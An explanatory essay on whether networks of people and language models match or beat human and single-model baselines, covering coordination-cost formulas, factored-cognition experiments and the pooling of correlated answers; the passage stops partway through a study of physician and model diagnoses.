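# Networks of people and language models: whether they match the average human, and what coordination costs them

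## What is claimed, and what would count as success

A hybrid network is a group of several people and one or more language models (the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that together produce a single output, such as an answer, a forecast, a diagnosis or a piece of software. Many offices already work this way. The strong claim about such networks is that people and language models linked by software already form a generally capable system, one that can take on almost any intellectual task an ordinary person can. If that is right, nobody needs to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's range of abilities, because the people and models already exist and only need to be connected.

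*A mechanism for achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, which a company calling itself Triple Hexagon Corp posted on OpenAI's community forum in late 2023, makes the bluntest version of the claim. Its proposed system includes language models, apps, old office software and human brains, as well as yeast or algae for certain pathfinding problems. Apps carry messages between the parts, and people make the connections that apps can't. The company says the result "meets every single criteria for an AGI", though it doesn't sit on one server. In support, it describes a handful of workflows. In one, a news feed updates, an app passes the update to a language model, and the model emails the affected staff. In another, an employee gives a contract to a model, which highlights the worrying clauses for a lawyer. These are sensible office automations, but the company reports no test results for any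 of them.

The claim is also trivially true in one sense. A network that sends every question to one competent adult has the range of a competent adult, and a network that forwards a strong model's answers unchanged is as good as that model. The useful question is therefore how much linking people and models adds to what they could do separately, and how much overhead it creates.

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the company Unanimous AI, has a version of the claim with a product and studies behind it. In an essay for Big Think, he observes that conversation works best among four to seven people and turns into monologues by ten or twelve. His company's platform, Thinkscape, splits a large group into small ones and gives each an AI "surrogate" that carries points between conversations without adding its own. Rosenberg calls the goal "collective superintelligence" and says he wants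 to keep people in the loop because he thinks the alternative is replacing them. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) had 241 people estimate the number of gumballs in a jar, which falls far short of demonstrating superintelligence. Later studies add IQ questions and basketball forecasts, but in the essay Rosenberg compares the results only with those of individuals, averaged answers, gamblers and a prediction market, not with those of a language model working alone.

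Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the idea its academic form. Human intelligence was always collective, they argue, and the next leap will come from "many humans and many AIs collaborating in shifting configurations". The experiment they lean on concerns something else, though: single reasoning models that stage an argument among several voices inside their own working. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) has a neighbouring idea, "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each fall short of it. (An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reacting to what comes back.)

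These ideas predate language models. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart drew up a programme for "augmenting human intellect" that treated a person, their tools and their training as one system. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* leaves out computers and treats organised groups of people as superhuman intelligences that already exist. In most of the old experiments it collects, groups did better than individuals, but there were exceptions. A 1938 study found no group advantage at composing crossword puzzles, and in a 1952 study groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. A commenter under the article objected that "superintelligence" is the wrong word for companies, because they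 persist for years in mistakes that are plain to outsiders.

### How the members interact

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, point out that a hybrid network has different kinds of links as well as different kinds of members. Two models can exchange text quickly and almost without loss. A link between a person and a model is limited by how fast the person reads. Links between people are slow and noisy, but they carry trust, which the other links mostly don't. How much these differences matter depends on how the members work together, and there are three basic arrangements.

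In pooling, people and models answer independently, without conversing, and a rule (a vote, an average, a ranking) combines their answers. Pooling works because independent mistakes tend to cancel, so its success depends almost entirely on error correlation, the degree to which participants get the same questions wrong. Five copies of one model are much less useful here than five participants whose mistakes are independent.

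In a live conversation, the members see and answer one another. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish this from pooling, which they class as "wisdom of crowds", though they acknowledge that the literature is unclear about the distinction. Members who talk can catch each other's errors, but they can also persuade each other of new ones. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw one another's judgments converged, became more confident and were collectively less accurate.

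Divided work needs an orchestrator, a person or model that splits the task, hands out the parts and merges the results. When one person directs many models, Hemmatian and colleagues expect output to grow with the number of models, leaving that person with a growing backlog of work to check. They label this a conjecture, though it seems plausible.

Real systems mix the three. A team might divide a report into chapters, argue about the hard one and vote on the title.

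### Better than whom?

"The network outperformed humans" can mean several things, and the same network can succeed under one meaning and fail under another. Suppose five people and one language model take a test of 100 questions. All the figures here are invented.

| Who takes the test | Correct answers | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| A typical person alone | 60 | 60 minutes |
| The best of the five people, alone | 74 | 60 minutes |
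| The five people together, without AI | 78 | 80 minutes |
| The language model alone | 90 | 3 minutes |
| The hybrid network (five people and the model) | 84 | 70 minutes |

The first four rows are the scores to compare the network's score with. The typical person's score is the average-human bar, and the network beats it by 24 points. The best member's score matters because a group that can't beat its best member might do better to ask that person, if anyone can tell in advance who she is. The score of the five people without AI shows how much of the gain comes from having five people. The model's score is the single-system baseline, and a fair comparison requires giving the model the same task, the same tools and a stated budget of time and computation.

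This network beat the average participant, the best participant and an all-human team, but the language models would have got the most answers right without any people involved.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines the standard terms. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that the combination does better than the best of its parts alone. The invented network shows augmentation but not synergy, because it scores 84, against 60 for people alone and 90 for its best part alone. Vaccaro et al. note that most people who promote human-AI systems are implicitly promising synergy, since otherwise one would just use the better part. Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor must sign the diagnosis, for example, the AI is useful if it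 improves the doctor's diagnoses.

Experiments have found both synergy and augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier set of experiments that gave people advice from an AI of the same accuracy, through the same interface, on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%, so the AI's advice helped people, but the two together did worse than the AI alone. At classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Across the 106 experiments they reviewed, the average result was augmentation without synergy, as with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern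 for generative AI.

Most of those experiments had people taking advice from an AI. In a network, the human baseline could be the typical member, the best member, or all the people working together. To support a serious claim of synergy, the network has to outperform all three, as well as the model. This test is stricter than the usual reading of the standard definition of "hybrid intelligence", quoted by Hemmatian and colleagues. That definition already requires results superior to what people and machines could achieve separately, but a network that fails the test is still a hybrid network, even if it performs poorly.

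The bars also depend on which model is used and what tools people have. A network that scores 84 would clear every bar if the model in the table scored 75 alone, but would fall 13 points short of the single-system baseline if the model scored 97. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that people become more capable as their tools improve. If the typical person may consult the model during the test, she can copy its answers and score 90, which makes the average-human bar the same as the single-system baseline. The comparison therefore means very little unless the typical person works without the model.

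### What "across intellectual tasks" demands

Success at guessing the number of gumballs in a jar, or at answering IQ questions, shows only that a network is good at those tasks. A claim of general capability needs evidence from many different kinds of tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published yardstick. It requires an AGI to equal or beat a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and it scores this by drawing on the tests psychologists use on people. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The equal weights prevent a system from reaching a high total by excelling in just one domain. OpenAI's GPT-5, the newer of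 the two models assessed, got full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, zero for storing long-term memories, and 57% overall. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) infers that parity has to hold across the whole profile, so a system that is weak in some domains fails however strong it is in others.

Measured this way, a network has both an advantage and a weakness. People form long-term memories without trying, so they fill the gap that GPT-5 had. But speed, including simple reaction time, is also one of the ten domains, and a committee reacts slowly. It could hand those items to a single member, but then it would no longer be working as a network. The comparison is also unfair, because Hendrycks and colleagues set their bar at one adult and explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's skills. A network that uses a chemist for the chemistry and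 a lawyer for the contracts is such an aggregate. It should beat one person on knowledge, so a win would be little evidence that linking its members helped.

Genewein and colleagues use a looser standard, the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is closer to the "average person" of the original claim. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The 2010 limit keeps the experts from winning by first building a superintelligence.

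Some researchers reject human ability as a standard altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contends that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and Evans and colleagues doubt that "human scale" means much when each person's abilities already depend on everyone else's. Both objections have some force against grand definitions, but much less against comparing scores on the same tasks, which is all that the average-human bar requires. Such scores are scarce, however. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor include robust comparisons with people.

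A proper test of a network would keep its members and rules fixed and vary the task. Psychologists have tested human groups this way. Cui and Yasseri describe evidence for a "c-factor", a general ability of a group that predicts its performance across many kinds of task and is only weakly related to the intelligence of its average or most intelligent member. A high c-factor in a hybrid network would be much better evidence for the strong claim than success at any single task.

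### Many minds or one fast one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. (Rosenberg uses the term far more loosely.) The collective kind does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

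*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a single fast system should be able to do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A collective needs a task that can be divided, must spend effort on communication between the parts, and can't finish any single part as fast as a fast mind could. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact online ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. The guide raises one counterexample, that groups bring diverse knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. Only experiments can settle whether today's language models do vary their approach or repeat one set of blind spots at high speed.

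The look-up is hard to share out because most of it is serial, meaning that its steps have to happen in sequence and extra participants can't shorten them. The serial share of a task limits how far a network can cut wall-clock time, the time from start to finish. In the invented test, the network took 70 minutes of wall-clock time, but it used nearly six hours of human work because five people were busy throughout.

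Some of those hours went on coordination overhead, which is the time, messages and computation that a network uses to divide, communicate, check and merge work instead of doing it. If each of the five people spent 25 of the 70 minutes reading the others' suggestions, arguing and voting, the overhead was a little over two hours of human time, not counting anything the model did.

Overhead is the effort that coordination takes, and process loss is the gap between what the members could achieve together and what they do achieve. In 1972 the social psychologist Ivan Steiner defined actual productivity as potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process. The invented network could have scored 90 by handing in the model's answers unread, and it scored 84, so its process loss was at least six questions. It was probably more, because one of the five people may well have known some of the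 ten answers that the model got wrong. Overhead and process loss can occur separately. A careful team can spend all day in meetings and lose no accuracy, while a quick show of hands takes almost no time but can discard a right answer that only one member had.

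## Mathematical models of coordination cost and speed

The invented network of five people and a language model has six members and therefore 15 pairs. In general, a network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each member can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten members form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so a network that grows from ten members to fifty has about 27 times as many links to maintain.

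Suppose, again with invented figures, that everyone in an office works 40 hours a week and that every pair needs to talk for half an hour a week to coordinate. In a team of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours talking, which leaves the team 355 hours for everything else. That total rises to 820 hours at forty people but falls to 775 at fifty, because each person then spends 24.5 hours talking. At 81 people, talking takes up everyone's full 40 hours.

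The software engineer Frederick Brooks described this problem in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, illustrates the law in Web Performance Calendar with a kitchen where extra cooks further delay a late meal.

The office figures assume that every pair has to talk, and most organisations avoid that with a hierarchy. Fifty people need only 49 links if one head directs seven team leads and each lead directs six workers. But a question from a worker in one team to a worker in another passes through a lead, the head and a second lead. If each takes half a day to pass it on, the question arrives a day and a half later, and the answer takes just as long. Each further layer multiplies the number of people the hierarchy can hold but adds two stops to a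 route like this one, one on the way up to the head and one on the way down.

Some detail is also lost along the way. If each of those three intermediaries passes on 90% of what matters, 73% of it arrives. If each passes on 80%, only about half does. A language model in the lead's role could cut the half-day to seconds, which is part of the appeal of Rosenberg's AI surrogates, but it would still be summarising and so could still lose detail.

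### When more members produce less

Gunther put the costs of sharing and of staying in step into a single formula, the universal scalability law, which he first presented in 1993 for computers with several processors. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, writes it in this form:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N workers as a multiple of one worker's output. The parameter a measures contention, the time workers spend waiting for something they share, such as the one lawyer who has to approve every contract. The parameter b measures coherency, the time pairs of workers spend keeping their versions of the work consistent. Because b is multiplied by N(N − 1), twice the number of pairs, coherency has little effect in a small group but outweighs contention in a large one.

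Take an invented case with a = 0.05 and b = 0.002.

| Workers | Output with no losses | Output with contention only | Output with contention and coherency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 22 | 22 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.5 | 6.0 |

With contention alone, output keeps rising towards a ceiling of 1/a, which here is 20 times one worker's output. With both costs, output peaks at about 22 workers, given by √((1 − a)/b), and then falls. Fifty workers produce slightly less than ten workers do. Microsoft's *Parallel Scalability Isn't Child's Play, Part 2* recommends the formula to programmers because older methods could give an upper limit on speed but couldn't represent a system that slows down as it grows.

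Gunther says that the law contains Brooks's law, with group conferences in the kitchen and private talks between experienced cooks and new ones as the two sources of delay. "Coherence Penalty for Humans", a 2018 post on the software blog Wide Awake Developers, also applies the law to human teams. The analogy with processors is good up to a point, but processors in a rack are more or less identical, whereas adding a tenth model to a network of people and language models is very different from adding a tenth person. Ten more models may spend almost no time coordinating with one another and still lengthen the queue for the one lawyer. The formula's a and b would therefore change with the mix of members, whereas Gunther treats them as fixed.

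C(N) also measures only the amount of work a network produces, not its quality, and a network that produces seven times as many contracts may also produce seven times as many bad ones.

### People as the slow part

If b is zero, the universal scalability law reduces to an older result, Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He derived it from first principles in 1967, when, as Wide Awake Developers notes, few people were building machines with several processors. Let p be the share of a job that can run in parallel, so that 1 − p is its serial share. With N processors the job runs faster by a factor of

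S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

and however many processors it gets, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

When language models do everything else, the human work is the serial share. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, 20 of those hours need a person's judgment, and models do the other 80 hours' work 50 times faster. The models finish in 1.6 hours, so the job takes 21.6. Models ten times faster again would cut the total to 20.16 hours, but faster models could never bring it below 20. Moving half of the human work to the original models would save far more time, cutting the total to 11.8 hours.

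Work that needs a person doesn't always have to happen in sequence. If four people can share the 20 hours, and each can decide without waiting for the others, the human part shrinks to five hours plus the time they spend on coordination. If each judgment depends on the one before, only one of them can work at a time, so the human part still takes 20 hours.

The same arithmetic poses a problem for the strong claim about hybrid networks. If a model could do all 100 hours' work itself, at the same speed and to the same standard, it would finish in two hours, so the network would take more than ten times as long as the single-system baseline. The 20 human hours are justified only if people spend them on work that the model can't do or that someone has good reason not to give it.

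Gustafson's law, from 1988, uses the same math but is more optimistic because it assumes that people use extra processors to do bigger jobs in the same time, rather than the same job sooner. If the serial part stays at 20 hours while the rest grows, a team could give its models a hundred times as much routine work and the 20 hours would matter little. This works only if the human part doesn't grow with the job.

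### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it doesn't. In Liang's account a task consists of E small decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct the errors and divide the work into pieces an agent can handle. Liang takes each of these four chores to grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so total human effort is

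H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing, per decision. Twice the task means twice the human effort. A better agent lowers the number in the brackets but leaves H proportional to E. In Liang's simulation of a 5,000-decision task with 30% of the decisions novel, human effort came to 0.84 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. Giving the person a more accurate agent that caught most of its own errors reduced that to 0.36, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort.

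Liang admits that the proportionality is "essentially bookkeeping", since the sum of four terms that each grow with E must also grow with E. The more ambitious claim is that there are only two cases. If an agent can take over a task completely, human effort stays about constant however large the task is. Otherwise, effort stays proportional to the task's size. Liang calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong, and it rests on five assumptions.

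| Liang's assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs its own instruction | One high-level choice may settle many lower ones, and effort could grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
| A decision is either novel or routine | The switch between the two regimes softens, but effort stays proportional |
| Checking means that a person inspects the output | Automated tests or formal proofs can make checking almost free, though specifying still costs effort |
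| The person knows from the start what they want | If they find out as they go, they must stay involved throughout, which strengthens the result; if the agent pursues goals of its own, the equation no longer applies |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Novel decisions become rarer as the work goes on, and effort could grow only as the logarithm of task size |

Liang expects the last of these to fail first, if any does. The result would not hold for an agent that learned a client's preferences over the first hundred decisions and then stopped asking, but Liang writes that no current system does this within a single task.

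Even if all five hold, human effort can be proportional to the size of the task and still be very small, as Liang's own reliability figures show. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 0.6% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time does so 36.6% of the time. To keep every stretch of work at least 80% likely to be error-free, a person would have to check in every 4 steps with the weaker agent and every 22 with the stronger. On a 1,000-step task, that makes 250 check-ins or about 45. At 99.9% per step, the person would check in every 223 steps, or four times in the whole task. Human effort is still proportional to the size of the task in all three cases, but four check-ins in 1,000 steps are not much of a bottleneck.

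Liang then adds more people, each with their own agents. The wall-clock time for a team of n is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

The first term is the human work, divided among the team. The second is the work of keeping people's intentions consistent, and the third is the work of merging what everyone's agents produce, which rises with the agents' speed τ. The first term falls as the team grows and the other two rise, so their sum is lowest at a team size of √(cE/(β + γτ)). For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang calculates a best team size of 100 people without AI, 60 with agents that double a person's output, 32 with agents that multiply it by five, and 18 with agents that multiply it by ten.

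The best team size falls from 100 to 18 because people have only a tenth as much work to share and because merging takes more effort when there is more to merge. The smaller shared workload accounts for most of the fall, since the best team size would still drop to 32 if merging took no effort. Merging matters more for speed. With tenfold agents, Liang's shortest possible time falls only from 100 units to 55, but it would have fallen to 32 without the merging effort. Total human effort falls much further, to about a tenth on Liang's formula.

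The reduction in team size also depends on the job staying the same size. The best team size grows with the square root of the task, so a company that used its tenfold agents to take on jobs thirty times larger would again do best with 100 people. Liang's advice to prefer small teams therefore applies to a given project, and it would be a stretch to read it as a forecast that organisations will shrink.

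Liang chose the values of β, γ and the other parameters instead of measuring them, and the paper's evidence is less rigorous than its algebra. For example, Liang cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they had been faster, and attributes the slowdown to tasks that were highly novel to the AI. But Liang infers the novelty from the slowdown. If the programmers had sped up, the same equation would have fitted with a lower ν. An experiment could refute the equation if there were an independent way to estimate ν before the work starts. Liang also offers the paper itself as a data point, reporting that the human effort of writing it with Claude Opus 4.6 grew in line with its complexity.

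### Faster tasks, longer queues

The formulas so far assume that all the work in a task is available when the team starts. In most offices, work keeps arriving and waits until somebody is free. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show that AI can shorten the average task while also lengthening the wait.

They picture a single pool of human attention and tasks that arrive at random. A task done by hand takes a fairly predictable time. With AI, a model drafts the answer at almost no human cost and a person reviews it. Usually that is the end of it, but some errors get past the reviewer and come back later as expensive repairs. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is

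W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, C is the team's capacity, m is the mean human time per task and q is the mean of the squared time. Because of the squaring, one task of four hours adds as much to q as sixteen tasks of one hour. Long tasks hurt twice over, since they last longer and more work piles up behind them.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of the time an error gets past review and adds an average of two hours and twenty minutes. The mean time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet when one new task arrives every two hours, using AI raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, a rate that would keep the manual team busy about three-quarters of the time. Above that rate the gain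 grows quickly, and at 0.9 tasks per hour AI cuts the average wait from almost five hours to just over three.

The example is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because W leaves out the time spent on the task itself, where the AI route saves nine minutes. When that time is included and one task arrives every two hours, both routes take about 93 minutes from arrival to completion. With these numbers, the AI route is at most a little over a minute slower overall, whatever the arrival rate. A fatter tail of repairs would make it substantially slower, and a customer who believes the job is finished may mind a repair three weeks later more than a slightly longer wait. But the harm depends on the length of the tail, which Bartolucci and Vivo chose for illustration.

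The result about reviewers seems more important. In a busy team, every minute spent checking one draft delays all the tasks behind it, so a sensible reviewer starts to let more drafts through unread. In one worked case, as risky drafts become more common, the probability of error at which a draft is worth checking rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore check less closely just when closer checking would catch more errors. This is a correct response to the queue, and it happens even when reviewers are not lazy or overtrusting.

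AI can also let an overloaded team keep up with its work, provided that reviewing and repairing the AI's output takes less human time than doing the task by hand. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each takes an hour by hand, the backlog grows without limit. With the times in the example, the team would have to send at least 61% of its tasks through the AI to stop the backlog growing. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a manager can easily overestimate the benefit, because repairs made by customers or another department don't show up in the team's own figures.

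The models leave out a good deal. They don't distinguish junior from senior reviewers, tasks don't arrive in bursts, and review reduces how often errors occur but not how severe they are. The mechanism also isn't specific to AI. The modelers acknowledge that outsourced or junior staff who work fast and sometimes leave a mess would produce the same queue. Records from companies and public platforms are needed to show how long reviews really take once agents start submitting work.

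### Can any task be split into small pieces?

The models so far assume that some of the work is hard to divide. Some people hope instead that almost all work can be divided, and that enough helpers with a few minutes each could do any intellectual task if someone organized them properly. The purest form of this idea comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Humans consulting HCH* imagines a person called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

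If it worked, the gain in speed would be large. Suppose each copy spends 15 minutes on its question and passes on two smaller ones. Ten levels would then contain 1,023 copies, joined by only 1,022 links, and would do 256 hours of work in 2.5 hours. Only the work along a single path down the tree would have to be done in sequence. Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether such systems would be as capable as the machine learning they were built from. He also thought that the more guarded Hugh is about what he accepts from the copies below him, the safer but less capable the system becomes.

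The idea that people can divide thinking in this way is called factored cognition. Ought (2020), a nonprofit that studied it, tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. The arguments supported claims about film reviews, and each participant saw only one step, without the review. Participants told true claims from false ones no better than chance when they judged the claims alone, but they did better with one or two layers of argument to judge, often by spotting an implausible step in the case for a false claim. Ought acknowledges flaws in the method. The participants also had the easier part of the job, because the experimenters had already divided the arguments.

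An earlier experiment, in autumn 2018, asked people to divide the work themselves. In a relay, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns, each handing their notes and code to a stranger at the end. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people failed because of a single wrong line of code that nobody had time to find. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same player said turns went well when the notes named a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

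The organisers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and they spread the volunteers over too many puzzles. The players also worked one after another in a relay instead of in a tree, so their work was about as far from parallel as possible.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the outcome was predictable. Anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people, he argued, knows that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems. In his favourite example, a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contract law usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who knows the law. He accepts that some problems split well, as production lines show, but argues that a method that has to work on every problem fails if even one part of a problem can't be split.

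He also argues that a long chain of summaries may produce something worse than an incomplete summary. In a big enough tree of helpers, some will send up claims that are striking but wrong, and people tend to pass on striking claims. What reaches the top may therefore be skewed towards catchy claims, even if every helper is honest.

Wentworth called his own essay one-sided, and he got good replies:

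- Copies of one mind share a goal, so they have no office politics. Wentworth answered that honest people with the same goal still struggle to know what things cost each other. One household that agreed on avoiding covid spent hours every week negotiating rules, until it set a price on risk and let people pay it.
- Ten minutes is a harsh limit. One critic had predicted before any relay took place that a hard puzzle would take more than fifty times as long this way, and thought that half an hour per person would make a big difference.
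- Big companies exist, and they keep hiring, so extra people must add something. Wentworth replied that a hundred people obviously do more than one. What he doubts is whether they can do it when no individual is allowed more than a small piece.
- A team of copies needs to work out a way of cooperating only once, because every copy then knows it, while a human organisation has to train each person. Wentworth accepted this one.

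If reading the notes takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for useful work and a thirty-minute turn leaves 22, so tripling the time limit allows eleven times as much work. Reading the notes takes as long in a short turn as in a long one, which makes it impractical to divide work into very small pieces.

Wentworth seems right about people, at least for problems where the parts keep affecting each other. An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten who had to explain things to one another constantly, until they all understood most of the project, because a fault in a laser might be easiest to fix by changing an algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each wouldn't have time for that. The replies to him are stronger for language models, which read ten pages in seconds and can all start from the same instructions, so dividing work finely is more plausible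 among copies of a model than among people. Experiments that vary the number of models have measured the overhead of dividing work among them.

### What the formulas leave to measurement

Some of these results hold whatever the numbers turn out to be, so they need no experiment to confirm them. For example, if one person must do 20 hours of a job in sequence, the job takes at least 20 hours. The formulas also help show which quantity deserves attention. A manager whose models are already 50 times faster than her staff should focus on reducing the human hours rather than finding faster models.

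These models don't provide the values of their parameters for a real network, and their results are sensitive to those values. Halving b in the universal scalability law, from 0.002 to 0.001, raises the best size from 22 workers to 31 and the peak output from 7.4 times one worker's output to 9 times. Nobody could estimate b that closely by watching a team. Gunther recommends measuring output at half a dozen or more different sizes and fitting the curve, which is easy with servers but expensive with people. The queueing formula requires a log of all the human time spent on each task, including repairs, kept for long enough to include the rare disasters. There is no agreed way to measure Liang's ν.

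Almost all of these models leave out accuracy, except as errors that someone has to fix. If five people each spend an hour on the same question and pool their answers, none of the formulas shows a gain, even when the pooled answer is more accurate than any individual answer.

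## Pooling independent answers from people and models

Averaging two guesses can give a more accurate answer than either one, but only if one guess is too low and the other too high. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 gumballs, and a person guesses 900 while a language model guesses 1,150. The average is 1,025, which is closer than either guess. If the person had guessed 1,100 instead, both guesses would have been too high, and the average of 1,125 would have been worse than the person's own guess.

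Averaging always carries a weaker guarantee, because the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the contributors minus the average squared distance between their answers and the pooled one. The amount subtracted can't be negative, so by this measure the average is never worse than a typical contributor, though it can easily be worse than the best one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to a 1994 paper on neural networks. In the first version of the jar example, the squared errors are 10,000 and 22,500, which average 16,250. Each guess lies 125 from the pooled guess, so subtracting the square of 125, which is 15,625, leaves 625, the square of the pooled guess's error of 25.

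Douven (2026) warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that a more varied crowd isn't necessarily more accurate, because changing how far the answers spread also changes other terms in the equation. A newcomer who disagrees with everyone adds spread, but may also be very wrong.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose n people or models make estimates that are right on average, with errors of the same typical size, and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error. To get the variance of the pooled estimate, one adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each r times as large, and divides by n². The result is the variance that a smaller number of fully independent estimates would have had:

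effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with an error correlation (r) of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more estimates can't raise the effective number above 1/r, which here is 2.

| Error correlation | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

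In a hybrid network the contributors also differ in skill. If a person's error variance is 4 and a model's is 1, the person's typical error is twice the model's. If their errors are independent, the best weights are 0.2 on the person and 0.8 on the model, which give a pooled variance of 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8, a fifth lower than the model's alone. But equal weights give 1.25, so a plain average of the two is worse than using the model alone.

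If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the person is zero. The general formula for that weight is

(v_m − c) / (v_p + v_m − 2c)

where v_p and v_m are the variances of the person and the model and c is their covariance, which is the correlation times both typical errors. Here c is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, exactly as large as v_m. A weaker contributor therefore helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the stronger one's typical error to the weaker one's. Above that ratio the best weight is negative, and one should move the pooled answer away from what the weaker contributor said.

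Majority voting also helps more when errors are independent. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all get the same questions wrong. Groups of people fall somewhere between. When people worked without AI help in the cancer-diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%. With independent errors, the majority would have been right 75.6% of the time, so voting produced about a third of the gain that independent errors would have given.

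### Physicians and models on the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of pooling independent answers from people and models. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on case descriptions. The platform already held 40,762 diagnoses of these cases by 1,370 senior doctors, 139 fellows and 2,160 doctors in training. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B.

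Each physician gave one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model gave up to five. Software first matched the free text to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place and so on, with each score multiplied by the weight of the physician or model that gave it. The diagnoses with the highest totals formed the pooled list. Suppose, with equal weights, that one physician lists pneumonia and then a lung clot, a second physician lists only a lung clot, and a model lists asthma and then a lung clot. The clot gets two points and the other diagnoses get one each, so the clot tops the pooled list even though only one of the three ranked it first.

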